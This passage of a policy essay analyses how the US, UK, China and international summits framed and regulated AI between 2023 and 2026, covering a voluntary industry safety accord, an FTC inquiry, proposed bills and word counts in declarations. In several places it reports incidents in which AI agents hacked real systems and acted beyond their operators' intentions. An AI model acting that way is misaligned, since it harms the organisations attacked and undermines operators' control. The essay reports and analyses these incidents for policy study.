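The design resembles the way banks and listed companies check their accounts, and it is sensible because it does not rely on a single team to notice its own mistakes. But financial auditors work with detailed accounting standards. In 2002, after the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress also required listed companies to have independent audit committees and created a body to inspect their auditors. AI evaluators have no comparable standards, and nobody inspects them. The executives agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices for AI safety, so the companies will help write the rules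 that their own auditors apply.

The fourth layer addresses a weakness that the reports about OpenAI had exposed. If executives ignored their staff's warnings, better monitoring would not have been enough, and the staff needed someone above the executives to tell. A board committee could hear those warnings and act on them if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive. That is harder at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and so can replace the directors.

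The most notable part of the accord's framing is its wording on alignment. In 2025 the Commerce Department left loss of control off CAISI's list of risks. A year later Trump signed the accord, under which companies should monitor the alignment of their models and make sure that the models themselves do not hack. The accord also covers training, before a model is released to the public. The US government thus acknowledged, as it had at Bletchley, that an AI system could do harm without a malicious user.

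The reported terms are much weaker on what should follow. They set no deadline, no limit on acceptable risk, and no duty to publish audits or report incidents to the government. Companies should correct problems, but they did not promise to withhold a model until they had. The accord is weaker in this respect than the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included a promise to withhold dangerous models.

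### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The comparison is poor, since courts can enforce a constitution. As Mascellino reports, the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance also praised the administration that day for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

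A president's signature does not make a promise by companies legally binding. The nearest American precedent is the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023, which companies kept very unevenly as far as outsiders could tell. The 2026 accord improves on them because an outside auditor should be able to see what the public cannot, but the public will learn the auditor's findings only if the company chooses to publish them.

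A joint promise can still help. A developer that spends months on audits while its rivals release new models loses customers, and may decide it can't keep being careful alone. If all the leading developers accept the same checks at the same time, none of them is put at a disadvantage. This works only as long as each believes the others are keeping the promise, which again depends on someone being able to see the results.

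The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The text is consistent with both views, since it acknowledges that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense but commits the companies to them regardless. Huang's remark that "safety is how trust is earned" repeated the OECD's old argument that safety helps adoption.

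The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the White House would judge the promise strictly. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not show that the money influenced the accord. But when a promise has no legal force, the main sanction is the president's displeasure, which a large donor may have less reason to fear.

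Anthropic used much stronger language with investors. In a share prospectus that leaked at about the same time, it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has a legal reason to tell investors about serious risks, because they can sue if it hides them, but the accord gives the public no comparable right.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the White House, Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools and would soon name a new official to lead AI policy. On 4 October the administration announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The announcement set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors, which the accord had left undated.

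Choosing an intelligence office frames AI as a security issue. Intelligence officers can see classified reports on what hostile states are doing with AI, and they are used to protecting secrets such as model weights. But they usually watch foreign threats, and the incidents of 2026 began inside American companies. They also publish little, so outsiders may never learn what an auditor found or whether a company changed anything in response.

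An auditor's independence depends more on who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can end the contract than on the date of hiring. An evaluator hired by a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. One that works for an intelligence agency is more independent of the developer but may not be allowed to speak in public. Good auditors are also scarce, because people who can test a frontier model can usually earn more by building one.

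### Whether releases now need approval

On 4 December the AI publication Transformer went further, claiming in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, in practice, companies now need the government's approval to release a model. No published rule requires this. The June order disclaims any power to require a licence, and the September accord does not mention one.

The government's actions give the claim some support. In June it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two new models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. In September it asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. By then, officials evidently expected to examine such models first, and companies were complying.

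These cases show that the government can delay a release, but not that every release needs its approval. No developer in them refused, so it is unclear what would happen to one that did. The leaked terms of the June framework also exclude open models, so a developer can still publish the weights of a strong model without review. "Approval in practice" therefore reasonably describes how the government has treated some of the best closed models from the largest American companies, but it is too broad for the industry as a whole.

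Under an informal approval system, a company that receives a request from the White House lacks the protections of formal licensing, such as criteria it can read, a date by which to expect an answer and the right to challenge a refusal in court. The public also cannot tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe or because they favoured its maker. Sacks had opposed the June order because he feared it would grow into a licensing system. By the end of the year, the biggest developers faced some of the delays of such a system.

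### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

While the White House was asking companies to police themselves, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating two of them for possible consumer protection violations. The inquiry began that summer, and the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had issued subpoenas, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

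The FTC has no special power over AI. It relies on an old law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to chatbots as it does to other products. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. If a developer advertised that its chatbot refused to help hackers, but knew that the refusals were easy to bypass, the FTC could argue that the developer had deceived its customers.

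The same reasoning could make the White House accord partly enforceable. The FTC has often taken action against companies that broke their published privacy promises. If a signatory told customers that independent auditors check its models but never hired any, the FTC could bring a similar case. The accord's vague terms would make this difficult, because a company could argue that almost any outside review met them.

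Consumer law is less suited to the incidents that caused the alarm. They happened mostly in testing, before there was a product to sell, and harmed organisations that had never been the developer's customers. A finding of deception would concern what the company had said about its models, and might leave the models unchanged.

Even so, the inquiry is a change of direction. In July 2025 the White House wanted to review FTC investigations begun under Biden that might hold back AI. Fifteen months later, the FTC was demanding safety documents from the industry's two best-known developers.

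### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress were meanwhile considering three bills (SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER) that would let a regulator block dangerous models. The regulator could stop a model before anyone used it, whereas the FTC usually acts after a company has misled or injured someone. Such a law would take the frontier-risk framing further than the governments at Bletchley and Seoul did, because they let developers decide whether to withhold a model.

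The bills would also settle what legal authority the government has to regulate AI, which has been in question since 2023. Critics of Biden's order complained that he had stretched a statute on defence supplies to cover safety tests, and Trump's officials have relied on export powers and requests. A regulator created by Congress would have a clear legal basis, and a later president could not abolish it by executive order. Developers would know whom to ask for permission and could appeal against a refusal.

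The usual objections to licensing would still apply. A regulator that can block a dangerous model can also delay a harmless one, and large companies can withstand a delay more easily than small ones. The regulator would also need a test of what is dangerous. If Congress wrote a fixed threshold into the law, it might become outdated as quickly as Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. If Congress left the decision to officials, it would have to trust their judgement and find enough experts to advise them. Models whose weights are already public, in the United States or abroad, are a harder problem because no regulator can recall them.

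The bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to introduce them again. The White House had also opposed a new federal AI regulator in its legislative framework of March 2026, so the bills would need either the president to change his mind or enough votes to override a veto.

### Several framings in one government

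In autumn 2026 the US government was thus treating the same technology as a national triumph, a hazard for companies to manage, an intelligence problem and a consumer product. The practical differences are clearest in the invented case from the beginning, in which a man uses a commercial chatbot to break into a hospital's network.

| Measure | Main framing | What it could do about the break-in | Can it compel the developer? |
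|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming order | Opportunity | Change the chatbot's name in the official report | No |
| White House accord | Frontier risk, with self-regulation | Have auditors examine why the company's controls missed the attack | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Security | Connect the safety audit with intelligence on hostile states | Not clear from what is public |
| FTC inquiry | Product | Act if the company misled customers about its safeguards | Yes, under existing consumer law |
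| The three bills | Frontier risk | Let a regulator block the model before release | Yes, if Congress passes them |

Part of the explanation is legal. The FTC's inquiry rests on consumer protection law, so it has to treat AI as a product, regardless of what its staff think about loss of control. An intelligence office looks for threats to national security. A president can quickly change the terms the government uses but needs Congress to create a regulator.

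Using several framings is not necessarily a fault, since a hospital could benefit from both better audits and consumer protection, but the framings can also conflict. Suppose an outside auditor finds that a developer's monitoring failed for a month. Under the accord, the company should want a frank report so that its board can fix the problem. An intelligence office might want to keep the report secret because it describes a weakness a hostile state could exploit. The FTC might demand it as evidence that the company misled its customers. A company that expects this has good reason to ask its auditor to put less in writing.

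## What the cases share, where they differ and what explains the changes

Between 2023 and 2026, governments gave very different accounts of what AI is and what it threatens. What they regulated varied much less.

| Case | What is AI? | Which harm or benefit comes first? | Who or what causes it? | What does the government regulate? | Which body acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–24 | Models that nobody fully understands | Catastrophic harm, joined at Seoul by growth | The model's capability, with or without a malicious user | Nothing new | Testing institutes and developers |
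| Biden's order, 2023 | A source of "promise and peril" | Security, with rights, jobs and consumers close behind | Capable models and careless use | Reports on the largest models; agencies' own use | The Commerce Department and other agencies |
| US policy of 2025 | The prize in a global race | American dominance | Foreign rivals and regulation at home | Agencies' use and purchases | The White House, with voluntary tests by CAISI |
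| Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025–26 | A resource every country needs | Growth and wider access | Unequal access and slow adoption | Nothing new | Investors and voluntary projects |
| UK AISI, 2025–26 | A tool for growth that can also do serious harm | Crime, attacks and loss of control | Criminals, hostile states and, by 2026, the agents themselves | Nothing new for developers | The institute, with developers' consent |
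| China's rules | A public service that produces content | Social stability, then users' welfare | Providers and users | Services and their content | The Cyberspace Administration |
| US order of June 2026 | A national strength that can also hack | Leadership, and defence against cyberattacks | Criminals and adversaries with a capable model | Federal computers; access to some models, case by case | The NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House |
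| US renaming and accord, September 2026 | "Super intelligence" | Prestige, and control of models | Weak controls inside companies | Official vocabulary | The companies, their auditors and their boards |

Only Biden's order and China's rules used published law to place new duties on companies that develop or offer models. The duties in Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. By December 2026, China was the only one of the three national governments with a published rule requiring companies to test their chatbots before launch, and that test is mostly about speech.

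Britain often changed how it talked about advanced AI but barely changed its powers over it. Ministers called loss of control hypothetical in 2023, put security first in 2025 and sought an international agreement on human control in 2026. Throughout, the institute tested models only if developers agreed. The United States changed both what it said and what it did, but seldom together. In 2025 the Trump administration talked about dominance while CAISI went on testing models for dangerous abilities. In June 2026 Trump signed an order whose section on models ruled out compulsory licences, and ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models.

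American officials did more in both years than their published documents showed. The British and Chinese governments wrote more about frontier risk than they required anyone to do about it. On content, however, China added one binding rule after another with little talk of catastrophe. The summits' wording changed the most, but no company had to do anything differently as a result.

### Counting the words

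A hand count of five words in the four summit declarations gives the following rates per 1,000 words, with the number of uses in brackets.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approximate) | 1,135 | 680 | 795 | 890 |
| "Risk" | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 0 |
| "Safety" | 10.6 (12) | 11.8 (8) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
| "Security" | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 (2) |
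| "Innovation" | 1.8 (2) | 4.4 (3) | 3.8 (3) | 3.4 (3) |
| "Opportunity" | 2.6 (3) | 2.9 (2) | 1.3 (1) | 1.1 (1) |

The count uses the texts the UK government published of the Bletchley Declaration and the leaders' *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade. It includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation", but not headings, annexes, lists of signatories or related words such as "safe", "innovative" and "cybersecurity".

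Use of the word "risk" fell most steeply between Bletchley and Seoul, within seven months and while Biden and Sunak were both still in office. "Safety" held steady at Seoul, halved in Paris and then disappeared. The words for benefits followed a less regular pattern. "Innovation" peaked at Seoul, and "opportunity" was more common at the two earlier summits than at the two later ones. By this count, governments wrote less about risk after Seoul, but also slightly less about innovation and opportunity.

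Counts this small can mislead. One extra use of a word changes its rate by about one per 1,000. "Security" appears once in the Bletchley text, in the phrase "food security", although the governments there worried a good deal about cyberattacks. At Seoul, three of the eight uses of "safety" are in the formula "safety, innovation and inclusivity" and three more are in the names of a summit and two documents. The results also depend on which words are counted. "Adoption" appears six times in the New Delhi text and never in the Bletchley text, so a list that included it would have shown the opportunity framing growing. Word counts also can't show who has to do what. These figures exclude the Seoul ministers' statement, a separate document with the most exact description of severe risks in the series.

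### Larger studies of policy texts

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills that never became law. A language model scored each document on 24 kinds of risk. To get the top score for a risk, a document had to set out clear measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more.

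| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |
| The welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

Nearly half the documents mention weak security, but fewer than 6% mention the idea behind most fears of losing control. Hung and colleagues also found that 415 documents refer to national security and only 93 to finance, which experts rated as extremely vulnerable to most of the risks. Banks and hospitals are already subject to many general rules that the sample leaves out, so low coverage of those sectors may be harmless. The same explanation does not apply to runaway AI, because no older body of law deals with it.

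The study pools three presidential terms, so it cannot show whether attention to a risk rose or fell when Trump replaced Biden, and it stops before the incidents of 2026. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the research team also chose its language model for scoring after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents.

Guo and Zhang compared EU, American and Chinese texts and found that "safety" has different neighbours in each. They also looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbours, and treat those terms as signs of where a government applies its power. In the EU texts the leading term is "conformity assessment", the check that some products must pass before sale. In the American texts the leading terms are areas of use, such as education, employment and finance, and in the Chinese texts they are generated content and labelling. Guo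 and Zhang conclude that the EU governs a product it can certify, the United States a system it can make more reliable, and China a service and the content it publishes.

This fits the Chinese filing test very well. It fits recent American policy less well, because the texts Guo and Zhang studied end in 2025 and include Biden's order, which has sections on jobs and civil rights. A secret NSA test of hacking ability has little to do with education or employment. Guo and Zhang think these differences make it nearly impossible to coordinate internationally through technical adjustments alone. That seems too strong, because the American and Chinese governments can both recognise an agent breaking into a server, even if their laws describe it differently. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and British and American testers have examined the same models together.

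*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* used human coders to examine 35 African government statements and the strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. One of its categories, "Development Champions", covers governments that present AI mainly as a source of growth and pay little attention to risk. Their framing is close to that of the New Delhi declaration.

### Governments, rivals and lobbyists

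Trump's return to office is the most obvious explanation for the shift in 2025. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* in Lawfare, calls it a major factor but doubts that it is enough to explain the shift. The timing supports both points. Trump ended the reporting duties on his first day, and nothing else explains that date. But the word "risk" had already become much rarer at the Seoul summit, and France was planning its summit on AI's opportunities before the US election. In Britain, the party that won power in July 2024 had promised binding rules, but it then published a growth plan and no bill.

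New governments explain sudden legal changes well, but they do little to explain what worries officials. The events of 2026 are harder to explain this way. That year, the president who had revoked Biden's order signed one of his own on dangerous models. In London, Narayan was writing about "very rapid progress" in March, four months before Burnham became prime minister. Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, mentions new leadership in Brussels as well as Washington, but Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission before and after the change.

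The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, but the release did not cause the repeal, which Republicans had promised months earlier. The shock came a week later, when Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company before it. Kraus reports that an influential Trump donor called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". By then Trump had signed both of his January orders.

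In response to R1, Kyle told the British institute to test models from any country, and CAISI published comparisons of DeepSeek's models with American ones. The White House was probably also responding to R1 when it backed open American models in July 2025, since R1 had shown how quickly a free model can spread.

Rivalry with China predates the shift in 2025, however. Biden tightened controls on chip exports while he was asking developers for safety reports, and in late 2024 a congressional commission proposed a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire superhuman AI. The rivalry has also been used to support opposite policies. David Sacks used it to stop Trump from signing the order in May 2026, and three weeks later officials cited foreign adversaries when they restricted Anthropic's models. China is in the same race but kept adding rules for its own companies. Competition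 therefore explains the language of American policy better than its direction, and companies adopted that language too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found such language throughout the leading developers' advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan, including Google's description of a "global AI competition".

That advice was part of a large public consultation. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed all 10,068 published comments, 45 of them in depth. They discarded 485 as frivolous, vague or off topic and used a language model to sort the rest by sender and outlook. On a trial set, two models agreed on the type of sender about 99% of the time and on the outlook about 85% of the time. Sixteen comments came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, including private citizens, universities,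 banks and trade associations. The technology industry mostly wanted light regulation, with Anthropic the notable exception. Civil society groups gave more weight to accountability and reducing harm.

The plan that followed was much closer to what the industry had asked for. The industry's views prevailed, but this is weak evidence that lobbying changed anyone's mind, because Trump had set the policy in January and invited comments only in February. The industry was also well represented earlier, when politicians were more cautious. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. If companies had the senators' attention in both periods, that attention alone cannot explain why the two periods differed.

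France fits the lobbying explanation better. Kraus recounts that France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy 18 months later, in late 2023, to oppose rules for them. All three had just endorsed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm. During those 18 months, France had gained a national company to protect. The French developer Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, had warned that the act "could kill Mistral".

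Investment kept growing after that. Fortune put the boost from the New Delhi summit at $200 billion, yet Britain and the United States returned to frontier risk within months. Investment may still have influenced their remedies, since nearly everything the two governments asked of developers in 2026 was formally voluntary.

### Incidents and voters

Of the possible explanations, new AI capabilities best match the timing of the changes. Governments first took up the risks of frontier AI in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Trump signed his June order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The White House accord and Narayan's statement to Parliament both came within weeks of reports that AI agents had attacked real systems.

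The counterexample is 2025, when governments said less about risk than before, even though models improved quickly and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it feared that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Scientists also published editions of the International AI Safety Report shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, with little visible effect on either declaration. Officials seem to respond more to events that threaten systems they are responsible for than to what models can do. This would explain why the June order covered hacking but not biological weapons, which, as far as the public knows, no one has yet made with a chatbot's help. There have been only two surges of concern, so the pattern could be partly chance.

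Public opinion might also be pushing governments. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,032 registered voters in September 2026 found that 71% would be more likely to back a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error is about three percentage points, too small to account for the majority. But the figure does not show how much AI matters to these voters compared with prices or immigration, and "guardrails" could mean protecting children, saving jobs or keeping control of powerful models.

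The poll also came three months after the June order, which Trump signed without a ceremony, and this suggests that he was not using it to court voters. The poll may have made the September accord more attractive to the White House. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, after every American measure in the table, so only the expectation of the elections could have influenced those measures. Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow the building of data centres. That is a different issue from frontier risk, and the Democratic victory does not show that voters wanted models tested. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will give a better idea of whether they did.

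Between 2022 and 2024, the years of Bletchley and Biden's order, governments became more cautious about AI while the public became more optimistic. Kraus cites Ipsos surveys in which optimism about AI products rose over that period by 10% in France and Germany and 4% in the United States. Voters may help to explain why American conservatives such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon want compulsory reviews, but they cannot explain the same change in China, which has no competitive national elections. Its standards committee TC260 issued its strongest warning about self-improving AI in September 2026.

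Incidents are the most convincing explanation for why frontier risk returned to the agenda when it did. Changes of government better explain which rules survived, and commercial interests better explain why governments required so little. If incidents did drive the timing, a year with few of them could push frontier risk down the agenda again, even if models keep getting more capable.

### Did liberal democracies retreat from AI safety?

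Kraus made his case in August 2025. His best evidence is that a statement on AI and prosperity, issued that summer by the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, does not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the same group produced a code of conduct for developers that covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. Kraus found similar changes elsewhere. At the Munich Security Conference, AI companies let a pledge to protect elections expire without replacing it. NATO promised to adopt new technology faster and accept more risk in buying it. The Swedish prime minister called for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act.

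Others had read the Paris summit the same way. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, saw attention to safety fading but thought that "new Springs may be around the corner". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives talk, said that competition and innovation had overshadowed the earlier debate about safety, and found the first hint of this at Seoul. A year later, CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety* said that the world of Bletchley had "vanished".

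The reply is that technical work continued, often under other names. Kraus lists much of it, including joint testing by several safety institutes, an agreement between the British and Canadian institutes, and new laws in American states, but considers these exceptions. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* argues that safety still played a part in New Delhi, citing the declaration's passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". That passage is weak evidence because it commits nobody to any test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is better evidence because, although the British AI minister's foreword promised "security, opportunity and growth" without mentioning catastrophe, the scientists assessed the dangers at length with his government's support.

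The events of 2026 partly supported each side. Kraus had warned that governments might end up "scrambling to act under intense time pressure", and in June American officials did so, with an export directive and a private request to OpenAI. He had also worried about a lack of trust between countries, and in September the White House cut the British institute off from new American models for 17 days. Yet when Mythos Preview appeared, the British institute could measure what the model did in simulated attacks, because ministers had kept the testers and hired more of them after dropping the word "safety". If the British government had truly retreated, it would have had to build that capacity during the emergency.

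So Kraus was right about what governments promised each other and what they required of companies, and the reply is right about testing. The label "liberal democracies" is slightly misleading, because the softer texts were not a Western project. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that China stayed out of the Seoul Declaration but later signed the Paris statement. The return to frontier risk, by contrast, has so far been mostly national. The incidents of 2026 came after the New Delhi summit, so the Geneva summit in June 2027 will be the first in the series where governments can respond to them together.

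### Whether any government treats AI as an agent

Officials now call many AI systems "agents". In law and philosophy, the word has a stronger meaning and refers to something that acts for its own reasons and can owe duties or deserve blame. No government in the eight cases treats AI as an agent in that sense.

When governments discussed control, they sometimes described AI as acting, but they left responsibility and final decisions with people and organisations. At Bletchley, governments worried about unintended "issues of control" and in the same text made the models' developers responsible for safety. By September 2026, Narayan was telling Parliament that agents had done things their operators never intended. In his account the software acted, but his measures were for people and organisations to carry out. The White House accord is meant to stop models from hacking, and each company is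 responsible for its own models. Under China's guidance on agents, the user always has the final say. In his June order, Trump told prosecutors to pursue people who use agents to break into computers. The American documents that Hung and colleagues examined never mentioned the welfare or rights of AI systems.

There are good reasons to leave the duties with people. Fining a model would have no effect, and developers would benefit if blame passed to their products. But most such duties depend on fault, which depends on what someone could have foreseen. In the British institute's incident of July 2026, the testers had chosen to give the agents open internet access and turn off some safeguards, so one can ask whether they were careful enough. Fault would be harder to establish if a company followed every accepted practice and its agent still broke into a hospital's computer systems, because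 the hospital would bear the harm without anyone having clearly done wrong.

Strict liability would deal with this case. It makes whoever runs a dangerous activity pay for the damage even if they were not careless, as many countries do with keepers of dangerous animals. Courts would not have to decide whether the agent had intentions of its own. None of the measures in the eight cases applies strict liability to AI agents. In early 2025 the European Commission withdrew even a milder proposal, which would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to prove fault.
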